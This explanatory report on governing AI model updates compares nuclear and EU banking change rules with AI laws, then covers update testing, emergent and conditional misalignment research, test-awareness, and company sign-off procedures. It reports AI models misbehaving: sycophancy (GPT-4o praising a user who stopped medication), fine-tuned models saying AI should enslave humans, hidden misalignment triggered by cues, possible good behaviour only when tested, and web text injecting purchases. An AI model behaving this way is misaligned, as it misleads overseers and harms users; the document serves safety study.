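Even so, Olympus's decision is difficult to defend, and the nuclear criteria help to explain why. Staff could clean an open channel again if they had cleaned it badly, but if the seal leaked, contaminated fluid could collect where no brush could reach it. A nuclear plant would have needed approval for a change that could cause a malfunction with a different result from before, even if its engineers expected that malfunction to be rare. Under the vaguer device rule, a company could think mainly about the improvement it intended.

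### Three classes of change for bank models

European banking rules leave less to the firm's judgement, because they base most of the decision on numbers. A bank must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to its *risk-weighted exposure*, a total in which riskier loans count for more. With their supervisor's permission, banks may use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans are. A bank has a financial reason to favour a model change that lowers the total, because it can then hold less capital.

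Since 2014, EU rules have sorted changes to these models into three classes by both the kind of change and its effect on the total. In March 2026 the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that drafts technical rules for banks, proposed a revision. The table gives the thresholds from that proposal, *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026).

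| What the bank must do | Effect of the change on risk-weighted exposure |
|---|---|
| Get permission first | Falls by at least 1.5% for the whole bank, or at least 15% for the loans that the model covers |
| Notify the supervisor at least two months before | Falls by at least 5% for the loans that the model covers |
| Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year | Any smaller fall, or a rise |

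A bank might have a total of 200 billion euros, of which 40 billion comes from loans covered by its mortgage model. If a change lowers the mortgage figure by 1 billion, or 2.5%, the bank can report it afterwards. A fall of 2.4 billion is 6% of the mortgage figure and 1.2% of the bank's total, so the bank has to give two months' notice, during which the supervisor can object that the change is material. A fall of 3.2 billion is only 8% of the mortgage figure, but it is 1.6% of the bank's total, so the bank needs permission.

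The thresholds for changing a model apply only to falls in required capital, because the supervisor mainly worries that the bank will hold too little. Extending a model to additional loans creates a different risk, since the model may work badly on loans it was not designed for. The bank needs permission for an extension if the added loans amount to at least 15% of the model's existing total, or if it cannot prove that the data behind the model are representative of the new loans.

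Some changes need permission regardless of their numerical effect, such as replacing a simple formula with a neural network, or switching between the bank's own data and outside data when deciding how to rank borrowers. The EBA kept this list because the effect of a fundamental redesign may appear only at another stage of the business cycle. A model tested in good years might show no change in the total and then underestimate losses in a recession. Similarly, a developer can miss an AI update's new behaviour if the tests do not include the situations in which it appears.

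To enforce the ban on splitting a material change, the draft requires banks to assess together any modifications that are of the same nature or made at the same time. A bank may still split a change that takes more than a year to introduce if it notifies the supervisor of its plan. When a bank is unsure which class a change belongs to, it must choose the stricter one.

The draft still has a gap because a bank measures a change's effect on each model separately, even when the change affects several. If a new method lowers the bank's total by 1% through each of four models, the total falls by 4%, but no single model reaches the 1.5% threshold. The EBA accepted this to reduce the burden on banks. An equivalent rule would be unwise for an AI developer that uses one safety filter in a dozen products.

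Under the March 2026 draft, many changes would no longer need prior permission. A bank would usually only have to give notice before adding or removing a factor that predicts default, improving the data and then adjusting the model to them, or changing how a borrower is assigned to a model. For most changes to its own procedures for checking its models, it would only have to give notice afterwards, unless it removes a test or lowers a pass mark. Much like the nuclear criterion on calculation methods, that exception is meant to prevent a firm from quietly making its tests easier.

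The EBA's reason for the revision was that banks had submitted so many material changes that supervisors had little time left to investigate problems of their own choosing. Approvals came late, and flawed models stayed in use while banks waited to correct them. Some approvals took several years, according to banks that responded to the consultation.

The agency considered going further and relying on the numerical thresholds alone. It calculated that this would have exempted about 70% of the previous three years' material changes from prior permission, which it judged too many. Lowering the thresholds to compensate would have caught mostly harmless changes. The calculations used a sample of cases from 2022 to 2024, when banks were making an unusual number of major repairs to their models, so the results may not predict future volumes well.

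Banks asked for lighter treatment of changes that a supervisor had demanded, but the EBA refused, reasoning that a change needs the same assessment whatever prompted it. The EBA also expected models that learn from new data to change rarely, because the causes of credit risk are fairly stable. An AI developer that responds to new misuse every week could not expect changes to be rare.

The draft is not yet law. The EBA sent it to the European Commission on 30 March, according to the Council of the EU's *Banking Prudential (Basel III implementation)* (2026). The Commission must endorse it before it can be published in the EU's Official Journal and take effect, and there has been no sign that it has. Until the draft takes effect, the 2014 rules apply. On the day the draft appeared, the European Central Bank also announced changes to speed up its own approvals, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA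 final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach*.

### The words that trigger duties for AI developers

Current AI laws rely on short phrases, with nothing like the eight nuclear criteria or the banking thresholds. The table lists these phrases and their consequences.

| Rules | Words that trigger a duty | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" | Publish a transparency report before or with the release |
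| New York, RAISE Act | The same test of substantial modification | Publish the same kind of report |
| EU Code of Practice | "reasonable grounds to believe" that the case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined" | Update its risk report to the European Commission; if the developer chose to make the change, finish before release |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A "substantial modification" | Assess the system's conformity with the law again |

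California's statute does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The developer therefore interprets the law and applies that interpretation to its own updates. Outsiders can check whether it follows its published interpretation, but a developer could set a high threshold and still comply. A smaller frontier developer does not have to publish its interpretation.

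The phrase also leaves open whether to compare the new version with the last release or with the version in the developer's last transparency report. A developer that chooses the last release could change a model substantially through a series of small updates without ever having to report.

The Code of Practice is more specific, giving examples of changes that may undermine the case for a model's safety, such as further training, access to additional tools, or more computing power when the model answers questions. It also covers serious incidents and changes in how people use the model. These examples would make it hard for a developer to claim that giving its model a web browser was too trivial to consider. But the developer still decides whether the effect is material and whether it has "reasonable grounds" to think so, and a developer that has not tested for a problem may honestly conclude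 that it has no such grounds.

The AI Act's term "substantial modification" comes from a different part of EU law, on high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. It means a change after release that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that affects the system's compliance with the Act, or that alters its intended purpose. Developers can therefore avoid a new assessment by including planned changes in the initial one. For most kinds of high-risk system, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it decides both whether a new assessment is needed and whether the system passes.

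An article on the OECD's AI website, *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, summarises research by the Future Society, an AI governance organisation, and proposes clearer categories of update. Updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Small improvements in performance and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none. Developers would be encouraged to make updates that improve safety.

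The researchers analysed 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. They concluded that 61.1% of updates could increase *systemic risk*, the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, while 4.8% focused on safety and security. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number out of 143, so the researchers must have counted something other than changelogs, but they don't specify what.

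The larger figure, 61.1%, is the share of updates that could raise risk, not the share that made anything more dangerous. The article's examples of changes that deserve a full assessment include launching an existing app on the iPhone. The figure does suggest how much work a broad trigger would create. Nuclear operators fully evaluate about 1% of the changes they screen. If AI developers had to comprehensively assess three updates in five, they and any reviewers might soon face a backlog like the one the EBA is trying to clear.

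Sorting updates by type also has a weakness, as one of the article's own examples shows. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to agree with users. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication, the model congratulated them. The update added no obvious new capability, so a developer could easily have classed it as a small improvement. A change that weakens a safeguard doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories either, although the article clearly implies that such changes need attention.

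### Three updates on a screening form

Asking about a change's effects avoids much of this difficulty. The form below adapts the eight nuclear criteria to AI models. It assumes a law that requires outside approval if the answer to any question is yes. No such law exists anywhere today.

The imaginary chatbot is the one whose baseline allows it to search the web but not to make payments, and whose safety filter blocks texts with a danger score of 0.80 or more. Its developer wants to make three updates:

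- **A warmer tone.** A new sentence in the system prompt tells the model to be friendly and encouraging.
- **A looser cyber filter.** Security professionals complain that the filter blocks legitimate questions, so the developer wants to raise the cut-off for texts about hacking to 0.90.
- **Acting on the web.** The model would be able to fill in forms, book tickets and buy things on a user's behalf.

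As at a nuclear plant, staff would first ask whether each update could adversely affect a safeguard. A correction to the spelling of the company's name in the system prompt could stop at this question. The warmer tone would go on to the eight questions with the other two updates, because a more encouraging model might endorse a bad decision, as GPT-4o did. Suppose the company has added a test of harmful agreement to its baseline, and the new version performs no worse on it.

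| Would the update... | Warmer tone | Looser cyber filter | Acting on the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| make a known harm more than minimally more frequent? | No, according to the test | Arguable | Unknown; old tests do not cover actions |
| make a safeguard more than minimally more likely to fail? | No | Yes; the filter misses three times as many dangerous requests | Unknown |
| make a known harm more than minimally worse? | No | No | Yes; bad advice can become a bad purchase |
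| make a safeguard's failure more than minimally worse? | No | No | Yes; the model may act before the user can object |
| make a new kind of harm possible? | No | No | Yes; it can spend money without permission |
| let a safeguard fail with a new result? | No | No | Yes; hidden text on a web page can trigger an unwanted purchase |
| exceed or alter a fixed limit in the baseline? | No | Yes; the cut-off of 0.80 | Yes; the ban on payments |
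| change the method used to show that the model is safe? | No | No | Not necessarily, but it needs additional tests |
| **Who decides?** | **The developer** | **An outside body** | **An outside body** |

The result for the warmer tone depends on the baseline. If the company had never tested for harmful agreement, it could not answer the question about known harms, which covers only harms that the baseline describes. The possibility of harmful agreement would then count as a new kind of harm, and the update would need outside approval. The nuclear criteria are useful here because they give firms a reason to write thorough safety reports. A firm with a thin report has fewer analysed accidents to measure a change against, but more of its changes can create an accident that the report does not analyse.

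The looser filter shows how much can depend on the word "minimal". Suppose the old cut-off missed 20 of every 1,000 dangerous hacking requests and the new one misses 60. The main model refuses 97% of dangerous requests that reach it. If the two protections fail independently, the chance that a dangerous request gets an answer is

0.020 × 0.03 = 0.0006 with the old cut-off, and

0.060 × 0.03 = 0.0018 with the new one.

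The developer could correctly say that only 12 more requests in every 10,000 would succeed, and a critic could correctly say that the number of successful requests would triple. Unless someone has defined "minimal" beforehand, there is no way to tell from the form which comparison matters. The calculation is also probably too optimistic, because a request worded cleverly enough to fool the filter may be more likely to fool the model as well.

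The argument does not affect the outcome for this update, because the baseline lists the cut-off as a fixed limit. The developer needs approval to change it, even if the risk calculation is favourable. Fixed limits are blunt, but they are harder to dispute than estimates, and a regulator could reserve them for the few settings it considers most important.

The new ability to act on the web needs approval mainly because it changes what can go wrong. Screeners can recognize this without estimating how often the model will buy the wrong thing. Whether an update changes what can go wrong is therefore a suitable question for screening, when there may be no test results yet.

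Under current law, the developer could release all three updates without anyone's consent. California might require a transparency report for the web tools if the model is large enough to be covered and the developer considers it substantially modified. If the model falls within the Code of Practice, a signatory would probably have to update its risk report before release, because the Code mentions additional tools. The looser filter is easier to overlook because the model itself stays the same.

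A developer could still get around the form by dividing the web tools into smaller releases. It might let the model fill in web forms in March, save card details in April and press the "buy" button in May. An engineer who looked only at the May release could describe it as permission to click one more button. Under a rule like the one for banks, the developer would have to assess all three releases together before the first one in March.

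## Testing whether an update has changed safety behaviour

Screening depends on predicting what an update will do. When engineers retrain a model, they often predict wrongly, because the same weights produce all of its answers and training that corrects one kind of answer can change others.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained two language models, Qwen and Llama, to file science and technology news under Business, as a company with its own filing rules might want. Both models learned to do this. But Business was always option C in the training examples, so the models also learned to favour option C in general. They changed 22% and 31% of their answers to questions unrelated to sorting news, and more than four-fifths of the changed answers moved to C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options, the side effect shrank to 8% and 11%. An engineer who knew the update's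 purpose and had read every training example could easily have missed this side effect.

### Side effects on safety

Early studies showed that *fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model, can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In February 2025 researchers reported that training a model on one narrow task made it behave badly on many unrelated ones, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

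Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the original experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every example answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The questions were not a sample of ordinary use, so these rates do not show how often ordinary conversations would go wrong.

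The misaligned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer that measured only refusals could have missed the problem. The effect also seemed to depend on context. Training on the same code did not produce similar behaviour when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a security class.

A developer would try to keep insecure code out of its training data, but it could not easily spot some other data that can make a model misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-4.1, misaligned by training on insecure code, wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10% of the copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, roughly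 ten times the rate for copies trained on numbers from well-behaved models. When the researchers instead used the misaligned model's correct solutions to school maths problems, also filtered for signs of misalignment, the rate was about 8%, against less than 1% for the comparison models.

The effect appeared only when the two models had the same or closely matched starting points. This limit is not very reassuring, because developers often train new models on text from their earlier ones.

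Fine-tuning data may not need to come from a misaligned model to cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones, with no malicious content in either dataset. Of the models' coherent answers, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, comparable to the rates in some studies that used deliberately harmful data.

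Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases the model learned its task before it became misaligned, so the researchers could stop training early and keep over 90% of the improvement. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is dependable, because the model they tracked kept improving at its task after the misalignment had begun. When the effect does occur, misaligned answers can be frequent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material gave misaligned answers on other subjects between 27% and 35% of the time.

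A developer cannot tell from this evidence whether its own update will have such an effect, so it has to compare the updated model with the old one.

### Repeating the baseline tests

The first step is to run the baseline tests again on both versions, with the same questions, settings and grader. Comparing the new version's scores with the old version's stored scores is less reliable, because the grader may have changed since then.

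The grader is usually another AI model, since people cannot read thousands of answers for every update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on how far such graders can go wrong in medicine. In an audit of software that writes doctors' notes, changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the grader confirmed from 9% to 79%. In another evaluation, AI graders passed at least 89% of the answers that doctors had rated unsafe. A developer should therefore set the grader's version and instructions before the test and keep them unchanged, and have people check a random sample of both the answers it passes and those it fails.

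The number of questions depends on how small a change the developer wants to detect. Suppose the old version gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and the new one to 1.5%. A common standard allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (5% significance) and requires an 80% chance of detecting the change when it is real (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, the number of prompts for each version is approximately

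*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With these rates,

*n* = 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700.

The expected result is 77 harmful answers from the old version and about 116 from the new one. The table shows how quickly the number of prompts needed grows as harmful answers become rarer.

| Rate in the old version | Rate in the new version | Prompts for each version |
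|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 680 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 78,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.003% | 780,000 |

The last row is the example of dangerous advice from the beginning. Few companies would write 780,000 test prompts for that.

A small test can make an update look safer than it is. With 500 prompts for each version, a developer would detect a rise from 1% to 1.5% only about one time in nine. The rest of the time, it could truthfully report no significant difference. Under a stricter rule, the developer would have to show that any rise is smaller than 0.5 points, and would be likely to fail if it tested too little. If the update had changed nothing, the developer would need about 4,900 prompts per version for an 80% chance of passing, with a 5% risk of wrongly passing an update that had caused a 0.5-point rise.

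Testing both versions on the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the developer can then look only at the prompts where the results differ. In the best case, where the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed and on another 0.5% of prompts, about 1,600 prompts are enough to detect the change. In practice, a model may answer the same prompt differently on two attempts, so the reduction will be smaller.

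Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent safety tests at 5% significance on a harmless update, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It can set a stricter threshold for each test or repeat failed tests with new questions, but it should choose the method before it sees the results. Otherwise it could repeat each failed test until it passed.

For the worst harms, the developer may see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%. Both limits hold only if the trials are independent, and a test that rewords 30 questions a hundred times each gives much less information than 3,000 different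 questions.

### The same recipe can produce a different model

The developer must test the version it intends to release, even if it has already tested another trained in the same way. Even when the starting model, data and procedure are the same, chance affects each training run, for example through the order in which the model sees the examples.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested 36 training recipes by running each one 59 times. Every run trained a model to detect made-up answers. The pass mark was a score of 0.70, and guessing would score about 0.50. The average score was above the pass mark for 27 recipes, but 15 of those produced a failing model in more than one run in ten. One recipe averaged 0.88 and usually scored about 0.97, yet 12 of its 59 runs failed, several with scores close to guessing.

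Choi and colleagues propose counting the failed runs and calculating how high the true failure rate could be, using the same arithmetic as for test prompts. A developer needs 22 runs without a failure to show with 90% confidence that a recipe fails at most one time in ten, and 459 to show with 99% confidence that it fails at most one time in a hundred. Only nine of the 27 recipes met the first standard.

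A good result also may not carry over to new data. One training recipe had no failures in 59 runs, but 20 of 29 runs failed when the researchers used it to train models on dialogues. A company that retrains a filter every month on new examples similarly can't assume that earlier test results still hold.

The experiment measured the accuracy of detectors, not how safely a chatbot behaves. It is most relevant to safety filters, which are often small enough for a company to train 59 times, whereas doing that with a large chatbot would be too expensive for anyone. Some evidence suggests that the side effects of chatbot training also vary between runs. In one of Usama and Qadir's experiments, two runs differed only in their random starting number, but one changed 20% of unrelated answers and the other changed 9%.

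The practical approach for a large model is to test the finished weights, check their digital fingerprint at release, and test again after any retraining, even on the same data.

### Checking that nothing else changed

Baseline tests cover only the behaviours that someone thought to include. An update can cause harm elsewhere, so the next step is to look for changes outside the area the developer meant to alter.

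One approach is to test a broad set of behaviours and use a comparison model. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, as well as abilities, coherence and refusals, before and after fine-tuning. It also pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. If the models trained on each set both get worse, the cause may be the extra training itself rather than the content of the examples.

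In Usama and Qadir's method, the developer declares a *change envelope*, the area where the update may change the model's answers. A test then checks how often answers changed outside that area, without needing a list of bad behaviours.

Before training, the developer writes down the envelope, such as "medical questions", and publishes a digital fingerprint of the text. This prevents it from redrawing the boundary later to include an embarrassing side effect. After training, the developer gives the old and new versions the same prompts and counts how often their decisions differ outside the envelope. This rate is the *leakage*:

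λ = P(the two versions decide differently, given that the prompt is outside the envelope).

The test only measures whether the two versions agree, so the developer can use ordinary prompts from its users without knowing the right answers. The developer also has to report what share of traffic the envelope covers, because an envelope that included every possible prompt would have no leakage, and a regulator would learn nothing from the result.

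The test issues a certificate once there is enough evidence that leakage is below a chosen limit, such as 5%. An update with leakage above the limit has at most a 5% chance of getting a certificate, however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop. Ordinary statistical tests lack this guarantee. In a simulation with a limit of 2%, Usama and Qadir recalculated an ordinary test after every five prompts and stopped as soon as it passed. Used this way, the test wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, although its nominal error rate was 5%.

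If an update has no leakage, the test can certify it at the 2% limit after 451 prompts. If the true leakage is 1%, the test typically needs about 2,300. A variant that checks only one limit, chosen in advance, needs about 170 prompts in the first case and 1,100 in the second.

Usama and Qadir tried this on models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, mainly using multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. They began with LoRA, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. None of these updates qualified for a certificate, even at the 5% limit. The medical update to Qwen changed 22% of its answers to medical questions and 10% of its answers to other questions. Qwen's accuracy on the other subjects rose by one point, because slightly more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong, so an accuracy test would not have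 revealed how many answers had changed.

They then added a second training goal, which they call *anchoring*. While the model learned its new task, it had to keep its answers to a sample of other prompts close to those of the old version. The table shows the effect on leakage.

| Update | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, anchored | Llama, ordinary | Llama, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 3.3% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
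| Legal questions | 9.5% | 2.2% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Filing science news under Business | 21.8% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

All six anchored updates could earn a certificate at the 5% limit using between 200 and 1,750 prompts, though some needed stronger anchoring than the table shows. The researchers also tried anchoring with other training methods and model sizes, and tested 13 of those updates on questions they had kept aside. Twelve earned the certificate, but the researchers could not confirm that three of the twelve had produced their intended improvement, and an update that does almost nothing will pass easily. Anchoring did not work reliably on a third family of models, Mistral.

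Usama and Qadir trained all of these updates themselves. They also measured ten fine-tuned models that other developers had released, but did not try to certify them. Those models gave different answers from their originals on 6% to 14% of the questions, although none had general question-answering as its stated purpose.

The certificates can also limit the cumulative drift described earlier, because the total change outside all the declared envelopes cannot exceed the sum of the leakage from each update. After four ordinary updates, Qwen had changed 19% of its answers outside the envelopes, compared with 4% after four anchored ones. But if the limit is 5% per update, the limits add up to 100% after 20 updates, and the guarantee no longer rules out any amount of change. A developer releasing weekly updates would reach that point in less than five months.

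Even for a single update, 5% is a large allowance when the concern is safety. If a model answered one dangerous request in a hundred before the update, a rise to two or three could still be within the limit. But the limit cannot be set much below 1%, because rerunning the same model with the prompts grouped differently changes up to 1.2% of its answers.

The average can also hide a large change in one group of questions. One update that altered particular facts had a leakage of only 5.3%, but changed about nine in ten answers to questions about closely related facts. Usama and Qadir recommend a separate certificate for each group of questions that matters. An AI developer might use one for questions about dangerous chemistry and another for questions about self-harm.

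The most serious limitation is that no update received a certificate for open-ended chat. Rerunning the unchanged models with a different grouping changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's answers and 11% of Llama's. The method currently suits AI systems that sort documents or choose between fixed options much better than it suits chatbots.

### Expert probing and a limited release

After the automated tests, specialists try to make the new version fail. A chemist might break a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, and a psychiatrist might play a patient whose condition worsens over an hour. Specialists can follow up on odd answers, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow.

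Testers who look for weak points do not draw prompts at random, so their results are hard to turn into a failure rate. A fair comparison requires giving them equal time with both versions, preferably without telling them which is which. If they spend a week on the new version and an afternoon on the old one, they will probably find more faults in the new one whether or not it is worse. The developer can add the faults the testers find to the baseline's list of known failures.

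The last test is to release the update to a small, randomly chosen share of users while everyone else keeps the old version. This is the only test that exposes the new version to the full range of things people actually ask.

If the service with ten million conversations a day gave the update to 1% of its users, the new version would handle about 100,000 conversations a day. The developer would then need about eight days to collect the 780,000 conversations required to detect a rise from one dangerous answer per 100,000 to three. At the higher rate, the new version would give roughly 23 dangerous answers in that time, compared with eight from the old one. A full release would cause 200 additional dangerous answers every day.

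The developer still has to find those 23 answers. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about 100 false alarms a day, along with two or three real cases if it missed none. A few trained people could read all the flagged conversations, but without their review the false alarms would hide the increase.

Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest matching the evidence required for a change to its possible harm and to how easily the developer can reverse it. For a narrow, low-risk change to a medical system, they consider a blind comparison on stored cases and a monitored release sufficient. For a broad, risky change that would be hard to reverse, they want a trial in the real clinical setting. They also recommend deciding beforehand which results will trigger a rollback. But a rollback cannot undo some harms, such as a model explaining to someone how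 to make a nerve agent, so a limited release is a poor way to test for that kind of failure.

### What the tests can miss

Outside testers may be more willing than the developer to report bad news, but rare failures are just as hard for them to find. A government laboratory, for example, needs as many test prompts as the developer does to detect a rise from one failure in 100,000 to three.

Nobody can test every use of a model, so tests can miss bad behaviour that appears only in rare situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them normal and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who felt bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

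Mixing ordinary chat data into training can likewise hide the misalignment that insecure code causes. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate rose to 22% when the researchers told it to write its answers in a format used in programming. They found the same hidden misalignment in models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 examples of good behaviour. A developer that used such examples to repair a faulty update might see perfect scores and wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

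The models trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code may also be less safe than they appeared in the earlier tests. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data, it gave misaligned answers to test questions that contained cues from the training prompts.

An outside tester given only the finished model would have had little reason to ask about fishing, so knowing what was in the training data would help expert testers decide where to look.

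Tests also become less informative with reuse. If a developer sees which questions the model failed, retrains it and runs the same test again, a better score may only mean that the model has learned those questions. The same problem arises if an outside laboratory sends the developer detailed results after every attempt. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend basing release decisions on sealed cases that were not used to choose or improve the new version.

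A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Test questions can reveal this by being tidier than real ones, or by describing an unlikely situation in which misbehaviour would be suspiciously easy. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues show that small cues in a prompt can trigger bad behaviour. Signs of a test might suppress it, although the experiments did not examine this.

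This could mislead a developer even when it compares two versions correctly. Imagine a model that gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests in normal use, but to only 0.1% when it recognises a test. Suppose the old version recognises 20% of the test prompts and the new one recognises 80%. Their measured rates would be

0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2% = 1.62% for the old version, and

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.48% for the new one.

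The update would seem to have removed more than two-thirds of the harmful answers, but users would be as likely to receive one as before. Testing with more prompts of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion. Prompts from real conversations are harder to recognise as a test, but they are private and held by the developer, so an outside tester would usually need the developer's cooperation to use them.

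## Signing off inside the company

In AI, the person who decides whether an update's test results are good enough usually works for the company that built the update, which hopes to profit from releasing it. A company can limit this conflict of interest by separating the people who want a release from the people who can stop it, and AI developers have done so to varying degrees. American aviation has let employees judge their own company's products for much longer, with mixed results.

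### How to organise the decision

Suppose the developer of the imaginary chatbot wants to release version 4.3, whose only change is the warmer tone. The engineers who wrote the new instruction should describe what they changed and why, since they know it best. A different team should run the tests, because people who have spent weeks on an update find it easy to explain away a bad score.

A reviewer from outside both teams then tries to show that the update is unsafe. This reviewer needs to read the model's answers and try new questions, because a summary of the scores lets them check little beyond whether the scores were calculated correctly.

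One named person should make the decision, because in a large meeting everyone can assume that somebody else has looked into an awkward result. That person may be the product's manager, as long as a safety manager who does not report to them can veto the release. The safety manager's pay should not depend on launch dates, because using the veto would then cost them money. If the chief executive can override the veto, the board should receive written reasons for any override.

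The company should complete a record of the decision before the release, while nobody knows how it will turn out. The entries below are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry for version 4.3 |
|---|---|
| Change | One sentence added to the system prompt; full text attached |
| Compared with | Release 4.2, the approved baseline |
| Objection | Two of six testers found the model reluctant to criticise a risky plan |
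| Response | 500 new prompts about risky plans; harmful agreement in 11 answers from the old version and 12 from the new |
| Remaining doubt | A test of this size would miss a two-point rise more than half the time |
| Decision | Release to 1% of users on 4 May 2026; signed by the product manager, no veto from the safety manager |
| Reason to withdraw | Any confirmed case in which the model encourages a user to stop taking medicine |

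Companies are more likely to leave out the objection than any other entry in the record. Without it, a manager reading the record sees two almost identical scores and can't tell that a third of the testers were uneasy.

Correcting a spelling mistake needs only one colleague's approval, but the release software should block any change that lacks it.

### The developers' own procedures

Large developers describe parts of their procedures in their safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve included some kind of oversight, but only nine set conditions for halting a planned release.

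OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks or speed up AI research. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which explains the ways severe harm could occur, how well the planned protections work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reviews the reports. It can recommend release or stronger protections, or ask for more evidence.

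OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot stop a release. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and also appoints the group's members and chair. OpenAI specifies that its leadership can decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Only the board of directors can reverse the decision, and only if it hears about the update in time. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary or report a suspected breach.

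Most updates probably never reach the advisory group. The procedure applies to a change in a released model only if the change could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights, and making an incremental update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The group decides doubtful cases. An update that made a chatbot careless with suicidal users would not qualify, because that danger does not involve weapons, cyberattacks or AI research.

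In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law. Under it, OpenAI applies the EU Code of Practice's test, described earlier, for when to update its risk report. It also considers every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. OpenAI may run a "lighter-touch" evaluation when it releases an updated model, but it commits only to doing these "from time to time". OpenAI (2026) said the older framework remained the foundation, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

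Anthropic gave its safety official a stronger position on paper. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together. Once a model reaches a critical level of capability, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable. A company governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

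| | OpenAI | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Chief executive or a designated person | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A company governance body |
| Which changes to a released model trigger a full assessment | Those that could reach a danger threshold not yet addressed | A large rise in capability, or six months' worth of accumulated improvements | Meaningful new capabilities or a material rise in performance |

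Anthropic's six-month trigger is useful because it catches gradual changes that add up. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 in February 2026 with a policy built around risk reports, so the table does not describe its current rules.

All three triggers mainly concern what a model can do, but an update can also make a model more willing to cause harm without changing its abilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for complying with the EU Code of Practice, would also cover such updates. It requires a full assessment after a material change in a model's capabilities, *propensities* (what it tends to do), configuration or access to tools. An OpenAI update from April 2025 shows what a procedure focused mainly on capabilities can miss.

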